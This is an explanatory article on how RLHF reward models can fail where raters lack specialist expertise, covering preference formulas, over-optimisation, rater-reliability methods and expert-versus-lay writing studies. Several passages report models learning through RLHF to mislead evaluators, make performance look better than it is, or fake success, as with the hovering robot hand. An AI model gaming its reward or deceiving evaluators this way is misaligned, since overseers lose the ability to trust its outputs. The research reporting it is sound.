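# Reward-model coverage gaps in specialist domains: syllable counts, formal verification and expert-only tasks

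## How human ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it follow instructions. So developers show people several answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, fit a second model to those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a clear explanation or a good poem, because most readers can say which of two versions they prefer.

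Human ratings are useful only if the raters can tell which response is better. Someone who has never scanned a line of verse cannot say which of two sonnets keeps its metre, and someone who cannot read formal logic cannot say which of two specifications (formal statements of what a program is supposed to do) is right. This can create a coverage gap, a kind of task on which the reward model's score does not track quality because its training data contained little or no competent judgement. Researchers also use the partly overlapping terms "expertise problem" and "unreliable feedback". A bad sonnet does not prove that such a gap exists, because language models can write bad sonnets for several unrelated reasons, and telling those reasons apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

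### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic description of how human ratings become a reward. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI began with prompts, the requests that a model has to answer. Most came from customers trying out models on its website, and raters wrote the rest. Raters then wrote good answers to about 13,000 of these prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

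For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Researchers call these pairs preference data. The team fitted a reward model to this data. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that the raters would probably prefer.

In the last stage, people no longer rate the answers. The language model, now called the policy, answers prompts from a set of 31,000 that has no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to favour answers that score well. The algorithm also penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. This guards against over-optimisation, when the measured reward still rises but true quality falls because the policy has found answers that the reward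 model overrates. Developers can then collect new comparisons using the updated policy's answers and repeat the process.

Raters preferred the answers of OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But rater preference, the study's main measure of success, was also the basis for the training reward. If raters cannot judge some kind of answer, both the reward and the evaluation will be unreliable for those answers, and a good overall result will not reveal the problem.

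### From choices to scores

The step from "this one is better" to a number uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices probable under this formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores much more than an expected one.

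The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the answers their raters had written. A high score therefore does not mean that an answer is correct. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the winner of a comparison is often just the better of the answers offered, all of which may be wrong. The reward model also scores every answer it receives, including answers to kinds of prompt that no rater saw, and it has no separate output to indicate a lack of evidence.

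A reward model also has to combine many qualities into one score. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of an accompanying course, lists honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among them. Syllable count, if it affects the score at all, competes with these other qualities.

The formula further assumes that all raters are equally good at judging all pairs. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, dropped that assumption. They multiply the difference in scores by a factor β that stands for the reliability of this rater on this particular pair:

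P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

With β at 1, the difference of 1 still gives 73 in 100. With β at 0.1, it gives about 52 in 100, close to a coin toss. A chess master might have a high β on pairs of chess analyses and a low one on pairs of sonnets. For some pairs, every available rater has a low β, so choosing a different rater doesn't help.

They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk, with four artificial teachers who were competent in different regions of the task. When the training program picked a teacher at random for each comparison, the average final reward was 396 on the pole and 259 on the walker. When it always picked the most competent teacher, the averages were 756 and 890. Each average covers only five runs and the spread on the pole task was very wide, so the walker result is more reliable. The larger limitation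 is that the program could pick the best teacher because the researchers had set each β themselves, whereas with human teachers β is hidden. The experiment shows that matching teachers to comparisons can greatly affect the reward, but it does not measure how large the loss is for language models.

### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It used a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. Both qualities are useful for rating a public chatbot, but neither involves knowledge of metre or mathematics. In that sense the contractors were general raters, meaning people without specialist training in the task they were judging.

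In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the raters whose judgments were used in training agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group from the same vendors, whose ratings were not used in training, agreed on 77.3%. When the researchers held back one group of raters at a time, reward models predicted that group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. So the reward models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But average accuracy over all prompts can hide a complete failure on a rare subject. If one comparison in a hundred concerned verse, and the reward model did no better than chance on those, its overall accuracy would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the reported margin of error of 0.4.

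Much less is public about the people who rate answers now than about those who did so in 2022. Lambert describes vendors that supply "professional workforces" under contract and deliver the data in weekly batches. A small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. These workers are professional in that they rate answers for a living, but they may not practise the subject they judge. Buyers have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, which suggests that vendors treat people who can judge it as scarce. It is unclear how far this also applies to verse or formal specifications.

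The laboratories disclose little about whether their raters have specialist knowledge. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures. Twelve of the questions concern how a company acquires its training data. IBM satisfied all twelve, Google 33% of them, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI none, and the average was 31%. These scores are only a rough guide to openness about human work, because they also cover web crawling, licensed text and machine-made data. Three of the twelve questions deal directly with human work. They cover where newly commissioned human data comes from, what instructions the workers receive, and where the workers are located and how companies pay and protect them. None covers what the workers know, so a company could earn full marks without disclosing whether any of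 its raters understand proofs.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent public datasets are those in Nvidia's HelpSteer series, such as HelpSteer3. OpenAI published its rating instructions for InstructGPT but, Lambert says, later took them down. So when outsiders suspect that incompetent ratings caused a failure in a current commercial model, they are usually inferring it from the model's behaviour.

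### Rewards that do not come from raters

Human comparisons are now only one source of reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a verifier, a program such as a proof checker or syllable counter that decides whether an answer meets a stated condition. In AI feedback, another language model compares answers in place of a person. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, treats verifiable rewards and model judges as ways to scale beyond human feedback, which is slow to collect. Lambert adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models.

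A single request can combine these methods. One of Lambert's examples asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter, but a human or machine still has to judge the poem's quality, and that judge may or may not know about poems. Rubrics and verifiers also depend on competence, because somebody has to know which criteria to write down and which condition to check.

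### Four explanations for one bad answer

When a model does badly on a specialist task, the fault may lie at any of four points in the pipeline, and a different observation identifies each one.

1. The specialist prompts are missing from the data. No rater, good or bad, ever compared two sonnets, and the reward model extrapolates from other tasks. A search of the preference data would turn up few such prompts or none.
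2. The prompts are there but the labels are incompetent. When expert raters (judges with recognised training or practice in the task) go over the same pairs again, they agree with one another and disagree with the recorded choices. If the experts also split among themselves, the task may have no settled standard for anyone to miss.
3. The labels are good but the reward model cannot perceive the feature. Even after training on pairs that experts labelled, it does no better than chance on new pairs that differ only in that feature, for instance a line with one syllable too many, while a simple program tells them apart.
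4. The reward is right but the policy lacks the ability. The reward model ranks good answers above bad ones when an expert supplies both, yet the policy produces no good answer in hundreds of attempts, so training has nothing to reinforce.

Missing prompts and labels from raters who lack the relevant expertise are coverage gaps as defined above. A reward model that cannot detect metre, or a policy that cannot produce it, also leads to the same bad sonnet, and hiring poets to rate more sonnets may fix neither problem.

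A shortage of training prompts for a task does not always hurt performance on it. InstructGPT could follow some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its training prompts. Besides counting prompts, it is therefore necessary to check whether the reward model misjudges that kind of task. Prompts for a particular kind of task are also hard to count from published tables. Ouyang and colleagues sort their customer prompts by form, reporting that 45.6% asked for "generation", 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were brainstorming. A request for a sonnet and a request for an advertising slogan could both fall under "generation".

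Translation offers some evidence that a general judge can miss what a small specialist model picks up. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old model, built only to score translations, on the hard cases of a test in which a judge must pick which of two translations people had rated higher. For translations from English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. For Chinese into English, the specialist was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. So for translations into Chinese at least, the human ratings followed some pattern that a small model could find and the large one partly missed. GPT-4o worked from a prompt and had no training on those ratings, so the result doesn't clearly show a reward model failing to learn from good labels, and stronger general models have appeared since.

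The causes also reinforce one another. Developers prefer to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because that data works better. If that model never writes a correct proof, even expert raters have no correct proof to prefer, so the model's lack of ability limits the data. A later, more capable model may then be trained with a reward model that, for proofs, has learned only from comparisons between wrong ones.

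Outsiders can make only some of these observations. Anyone with access to a model can sample a few hundred answers and check whether any are good, or test a public reward model on pairs of lines that differ by one syllable. Counting the prompts and having experts judge the old pairs again require the preference data, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't release.

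## What happens when raters cannot judge the answer

### One comparison, two groups of raters

Suppose that raters compare two answers to a mathematical question. Answer A is correct and plain. Answer B is wrong and polished. Expert raters pick A 95% of the time. General raters cannot follow the mathematics, so they go by the polish and pick A only 30% of the time. If experts supply 5% of the labels, A's share of wins is

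0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.3325

or about 33%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score difference that best fits a win share p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the sigmoid run backwards. Here it comes to about −0.70. The reward model has fitted its data correctly, and the policy now earns more for the wrong answer than for the right one.

Adding a few more experts does not fix this. If x is the experts' share of the labels, the two answers are preferred equally often when 0.95x + 0.30(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x ≈ 0.31. Experts would therefore have to supply about 31% of the labels just to cancel out the general raters' preference for polish.

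If the general raters guess instead of favoring polish, A wins 52% of the comparisons and the fitted difference is +0.09.

| Who supplies the labels | A's share of wins | Fitted difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 95% | +2.94 |
| 31% experts, the rest favour polish | 50% | 0.00 |
| 5% experts, the rest guess | 52% | +0.09 |
| 5% experts, the rest favour polish | 33% | −0.70 |

When raters guess, the reward model still scores correct answers higher than wrong ones, but only slightly. If a longer answer typically gains 0.2 for its length, and correctness adds less than that, a long wrong answer will outscore a short right one.

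Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice, which widens the lead of whichever answer was already ahead. If three raters drawn at random from the polish-loving pool vote on each pair, A wins the majority on 26% of pairs, and the fitted difference moves from −0.70 to −1.06. In the guessing pool, the difference moves from +0.09 to +0.14.

### Random error and systematic error

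The percentages are invented, but the difference between guessing and favouring polish holds for any such numbers. Guessing produces random error, which averages out with more data. In the guessing pool, the majority favours A about two thirds of the time with 101 labels and about 98% of the time with 2,001. Experts would need far fewer labels, since a majority of five would be right 99.9% of the time. Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels in the same way. Rolnick and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits to over 90% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one.

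Favouring polish is a systematic error, so collecting more labels from that pool makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With nine labels, the correct answer, A, still comes out ahead by luck about 14% of the time. With 101 labels, it does so less than 0.1% of the time.

It is hard to tell from a dataset which sort of error it contains. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked human preference labels against a committee of strong reward models and found low or no agreement for more than 25% of the data. But reward models usually learn from human preferences too. If the committee's training labels favoured polish, it would agree with raters who favour polish, and their labels would appear reliable.

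Raters also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with competence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters each) and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Leaving aside cases where nobody felt strongly, raters picked different winners in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Different tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. So most of the disagreement was about taste or about what the prompt meant, and an expert would not have settled it. (Lay and expert readers can also differ in taste,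 particularly about writing.)

One of their error examples does look like a coverage gap. The prompt is a request for an efficient way to find a generator of a group in number theory. One answer is the Pollard rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other is the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Raters split over which was better, but both are wrong, so the reward model was trained to prefer a wrong answer either way.

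Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on this data. A model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average win probability of 0.79 on MultiPref pairs where the raters agreed and 0.80 on pairs where they disagreed. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.66, which are still almost the same. A large score difference is therefore poor evidence that the raters agreed, let alone that they were right.

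### How training enlarges the error

In the worked example the raters favour B by about two to one, but the trained policy can favour it by far more. Training balances the score against a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the starting policy. The policy that does this best multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score / λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If λ is 0.1, a score difference of −0.70 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 1,000. A policy that began by writing A ten times as often as B would end up writing B about a hundred times as often as A. A weaker penalty would increase the preference for B further.

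All of that happens even if the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly. Over-optimisation adds a second error, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters and training steers the policy towards the places where the copy is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) introduced the standard way to study this. Asking people to judge every stage of training would cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. It labels pairs of answers, a second reward model (the proxy) learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Researchers can then compare the proxy's score with the gold score at any point in training.

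They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is zero when every answer keeps its original probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. (This β is unrelated to the rater reliability in the formula of Daniels-Koch and Freedman.) The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, it would peak at a KL divergence of about 7 and be back where it started at about 55, while the proxy's score went on rising. With 90,000 comparisons and a policy of fixed size, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score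 would get.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data, but this does not avoid over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. They also found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL allowance, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

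The newest work ties the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. The logarithm means that data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

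Their proof also covers noisy labels, which change only the constant in front of the square root. That fits the guessing raters, whose errors average out. But the proof assumes that every label is more likely to be right than wrong, which is not true of raters who favour polish. In experiments with a gold model, the gold model is the rater, so these experiments measure the gap between the proxy and its raters but not the gap between the raters and the truth. Stopping early or strengthening the penalty limits how much either gap affects the policy, but it can't make B score lower than A.

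Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of what a system did. They proved that, under certain conditions, RLHF from such raters is certain to produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, takes extra steps to make a good impression, or does both. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot hand had learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. A rater who cannot read a proof has a similar problem to one who watches a video from a single angle, because two very different outcomes look the same to both raters.

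### Evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

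The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences and a task-specific one trained on people's ratings of arguments of this kind. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
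|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance. In the programming task, they put in slightly more effort, spending longer on the trained model's programs and writing more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

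Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these figures and found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they had no way to reward correct answers. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases was not enough to work out the answer. After they supplied the full text and switched to a newer base model with a longer context, training against the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not rerun the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, although they also found truncated text in the programming data. Wen and colleagues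 told them that the limits on the reward models were intentional, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

The criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give the reward model the material, but it matters less for coverage gaps. Without the passage, a reward model can score an argument only on how good it sounds, which is roughly how a general rater would judge a proof. The experiment therefore resembles training on a task that no one involved can judge, even if the researchers built it for another purpose. However, the evaluators were short of time rather than ignorant, and the study did not compare them with less or more skilled people.

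### Learning whom to trust

If some raters know more than others, the obvious remedy is to rely on those who know more. Daniels-Koch and Freedman showed how much this can help when the program knows which teacher is best for each comparison. They also looked at comparisons that span the teachers' areas of expertise, which no teacher can judge competently. Picking pairs of similar items makes these comparisons rarer. This raised the average reward from 890 to 950 on the simulated walker but lowered it from 756 to 580 on the pole task, possibly because very similar items teach the reward model little. Mixing similar pairs with pairs that the reward model was unsure about scored 939 on the walker and 794 on the pole task. With so few runs, these differences are weak evidence. With real raters, the program also wouldn't know who is competent to judge each comparison.

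One approach is to estimate from the situation how reliable a rater's feedback is. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper on reliability-aware preference learning, adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula according to how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their real preferences, so a label from someone who could not check the facts counts for less. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) go further and propose modelling what the evaluator believed the system had done. On that view, if a rater approves a program after seeing it pass three tests, the approval is evidence that it passes those tests but only weak evidence that it is correct.

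Other methods infer reliability from the labels alone. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the probability that each recorded label is correct, which also yields an estimate of each rater's reliability. It then updates the language model, giving more weight to the labels that are probably correct, and repeats both steps. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small table for each rater, showing how likely that rater is to give each label for each possible true preference. The table can represent a rater who is consistently wrong as well as one who is careless.

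Both methods depend on disagreement between raters to identify the unreliable ones, but disagreement doesn't show which side is right. In the worked example, the labels are consistent with A being better, experts being right 95% of the time and general raters 30%. They are equally consistent with B being better, general raters being right 70% of the time and experts 5%. A method that starts from the majority view will arrive at the second explanation and classify the experts as unreliable.

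Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, deal with this ambiguity openly. Their method gives each rater k a trust value α_k and learns it together with the reward:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α_k × (r(A) − r(B)))

This resembles the formula of Daniels-Koch and Freedman, except that the program has to learn the trust values, which may be negative. The method follows a rater with a positive value, ignores one with a value near zero, and reverses the choices of one with a negative value. If we set the experts' trust at 1, the general raters who favour polish have a value of about −0.29 on this sort of pair. They are wrong often enough for their choices to be informative once reversed.

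Reversing every score and every trust value at once leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot show which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two versions by starting with all scores at zero and all raters equally trusted, so the first update follows the majority. In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who always leaned the wrong way, but in none of the 200 runs with one reliable rater and three who leaned the wrong way.

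They then used the method to train simulated robots. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with one of four raters systematically wrong, the method reached a success rate of about 85%. The best rival method reached about half that, and the standard method, which weights all raters equally, stayed near zero. A further experiment with a simulated walker supports the distinction between random and systematic error. With two reliable raters and three who guessed, performance was poor after 500 comparisons but recovered after 3,000 to 5,000. Replacing one guesser with a systematically wrong rater raised the average reward at 500 comparisons from 263 to 533, because the method could reverse that rater's choices. When systematically wrong raters outnumbered reliable ones, extra comparisons did not bring the same improvement.

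All of these raters were simulated, and none of the tasks involved language. A more basic obstacle to using the method for specialist work is that each rater has a single trust value, which, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, cannot represent someone whose competence depends on the subject. General raters would earn a high trust value on everyday answers, which they judge well and which make up most of the data. That value would also apply to their ratings of proofs and sonnets, where they may all be wrong in the same direction. To fix this, a method would need a separate trust value for each subject and outside evidence of who is right, such as labels from known experts or test questions that measure each rater's accuracy.

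### When a reward model outdoes its raters

A reward model may score proofs better than its raters can, because it usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and verse. It may already be able to recognize a correct proof and need the ratings only to learn that people want correct proofs. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike asks the general question of how to draw out a model's full ability on fuzzy tasks once developers can no longer simply pay people to judge them.

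The best-known experiment on this is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. They trained a small model on a task, used its imperfect answers as labels to train a much larger model, and checked whether the larger model merely copied the mistakes. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

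If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the share of the gap recovered is 0.75. A student can do much better than its supervisor. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5, helped by a training term that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they differed from the labels.

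The result was much weaker for reward models. When predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, the larger model usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth. The test treated human preferences as correct, so it could not show a reward model improving on human judgement.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse mathematically when the student improves on its supervisor. In a simplified setting with squared errors, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's error in fitting the supervisor's labels. The student therefore gains when it has difficulty reproducing the supervisor's mistakes. Random guesses are hard to reproduce on new examples, but a preference for polished answers is easy to reproduce because any language model can recognise polish.

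In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable demonstrations and comparisons using small models and people who had little time. Repeatedly improving the demonstrations helped more than training the model on the unreliable preferences. This suggests that weak comparisons can still be useful for choosing better examples to imitate, even when they make a poor reward.

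Extending the worked example shows when the optimistic argument holds. Suppose general raters do well on easy questions, picking the correct answer 85% of the time when the two answers are equally polished. When two answers are equally correct, they pick the more polished one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons will assign values of ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73 to correctness and ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85 to polish. In the hard pair, A is correct and plain, and B is wrong and polished. If the model can recognise correctness there and adds the two values, A leads by about 0.89, which corresponds to picking A 71% of the time. The general raters would pick A 30% of the time.

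If the developers then add a large number of hard pairs labelled by the same raters, the advantage disappears. A flexible reward model will learn to ignore correctness when the question is hard, and the fitted difference will fall towards −0.85. For this reward model, labels from general raters on hard questions are worse than no labels. A reward model that can't recognise correctness in the hard pairs will score them by polish, as the raters do, so B will win with or without the added labels.

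## Where specialists and general readers disagree about writing

The worked example used invented percentages, but researchers have measured some real ones for writing by asking trained and untrained readers to choose between the same passages.

### The same passages, two groups of readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the most direct comparison. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with twenty sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. This gave 150 pairs, each with one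 human and one AI passage. In a second condition, the researchers further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, which gave another 90 pairs.

The 28 writers then judged the pairs, though never their own work, as did 516 college-educated general readers from Prolific, a research recruitment website. No judge knew which passage came from a model. To judge quality, they picked the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and picked the passage closer to it. Three writers and about twenty general readers judged each pair on each question.

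| AI text and question | Experts: odds ratio, AI win rate, kappa | General readers: odds ratio, AI win rate, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13, 27%, 0.41 | 1.82, 57%, 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16, 29%, 0.58 | 1.06, 51%, 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87, 58%, 0.67 | 5.42, 70%, 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16, 74%, 0.54 | 16.65, 80%, 0.26 |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the votes behind them. Each one divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds of winning, which makes it the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the AI passage won about 27% of the time. (The study gives the win rates for fine-tuned text, and the others follow from the odds ratios in the same way.)

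Kappa measures agreement within a group, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the quality of prompted text, the kappas imply that two experts picked the same winner about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%.

If the experts are right, general readers made both kinds of error described earlier. On style, their choices were close to chance, so they mostly missed a difference that the experts saw. On quality, they slightly but reliably preferred the AI passage, which the experts rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the AI passage scored 0.30 above the human one on general readers' quality votes and 1.02 below it on experts' votes. If the two groups' labels were pooled, experts would have to supply about 24% of them for the passages to tie.

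Other general readers also tend to prefer AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

The experts' training may not explain the whole gap between the groups. The experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the experts may have taken more care. They had also written passages for the same assignment, which probably made them unusually alert to how well others had handled it.

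### The reasons readers gave

The 28 experts and 131 general readers had to justify each choice in a few sentences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses these reasons. The experts, task and models are the same as in the larger study, so this is a closer look at one experiment and does not count as a second confirmation.

General readers mostly rewarded passages that flowed well, seemed organised and were easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. Experts wrote longer justifications, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the passage revealed about a character's inner life, and whether an image served the theme. They also tended to notice the same flaws. For example, two experts judging an imitation of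 Annie Ernaux both marked down the same passage for explaining too much.

Sometimes experts and general readers noticed the same feature and drew opposite conclusions. In one pair of passages, an expert praised one for its idiosyncratic voice, full of internet slang that suited the character. A general reader found it hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the other passage for its simple language. Another general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences.

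In this analysis, Chakrabarty and Dhillon let the majority decide each pair. When judging quality, experts preferred the human passage to prompted AI text in 82.7% of pairs, and general readers did so in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and general readers in 68.9%. The difference between the groups after fine-tuning was not significant, but they had only 90 pairs. The larger study, which counted every individual vote, found that general readers still favoured the fine-tuned text by a wider margin than experts did.

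Experts disliked the prompted text partly because of its clichés. When Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, it flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly Pangram rated a prompted passage as AI writing, the less likely experts were to prefer it. This relationship was much weaker among general readers. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the relationship among experts, and three measures of style together accounted for about a quarter. The rest has no clear explanation. The experts may have responded to qualities that the three measures don't capture, or suspected that a machine wrote the passage and marked it down for that.

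### Poems with and without a label

Studies of poetry make that suspicion plausible. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-expert readers poems by famous poets and poems that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in their style. Over 16,340 judgements, readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They were more likely to think a poem was written by a human when it was by AI than when it was by a real poet.

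In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. One group read that each poem was by a named poet, another read that an AI program had written it, and a third read nothing about its origin. According to Nature Asia, the regional site of the journal's publisher, the group told that the poems were by AI gave lower ratings on thirteen qualities, regardless of who or what had written them. The group given no information about origin rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI poems easier to understand because they were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine incoherence.

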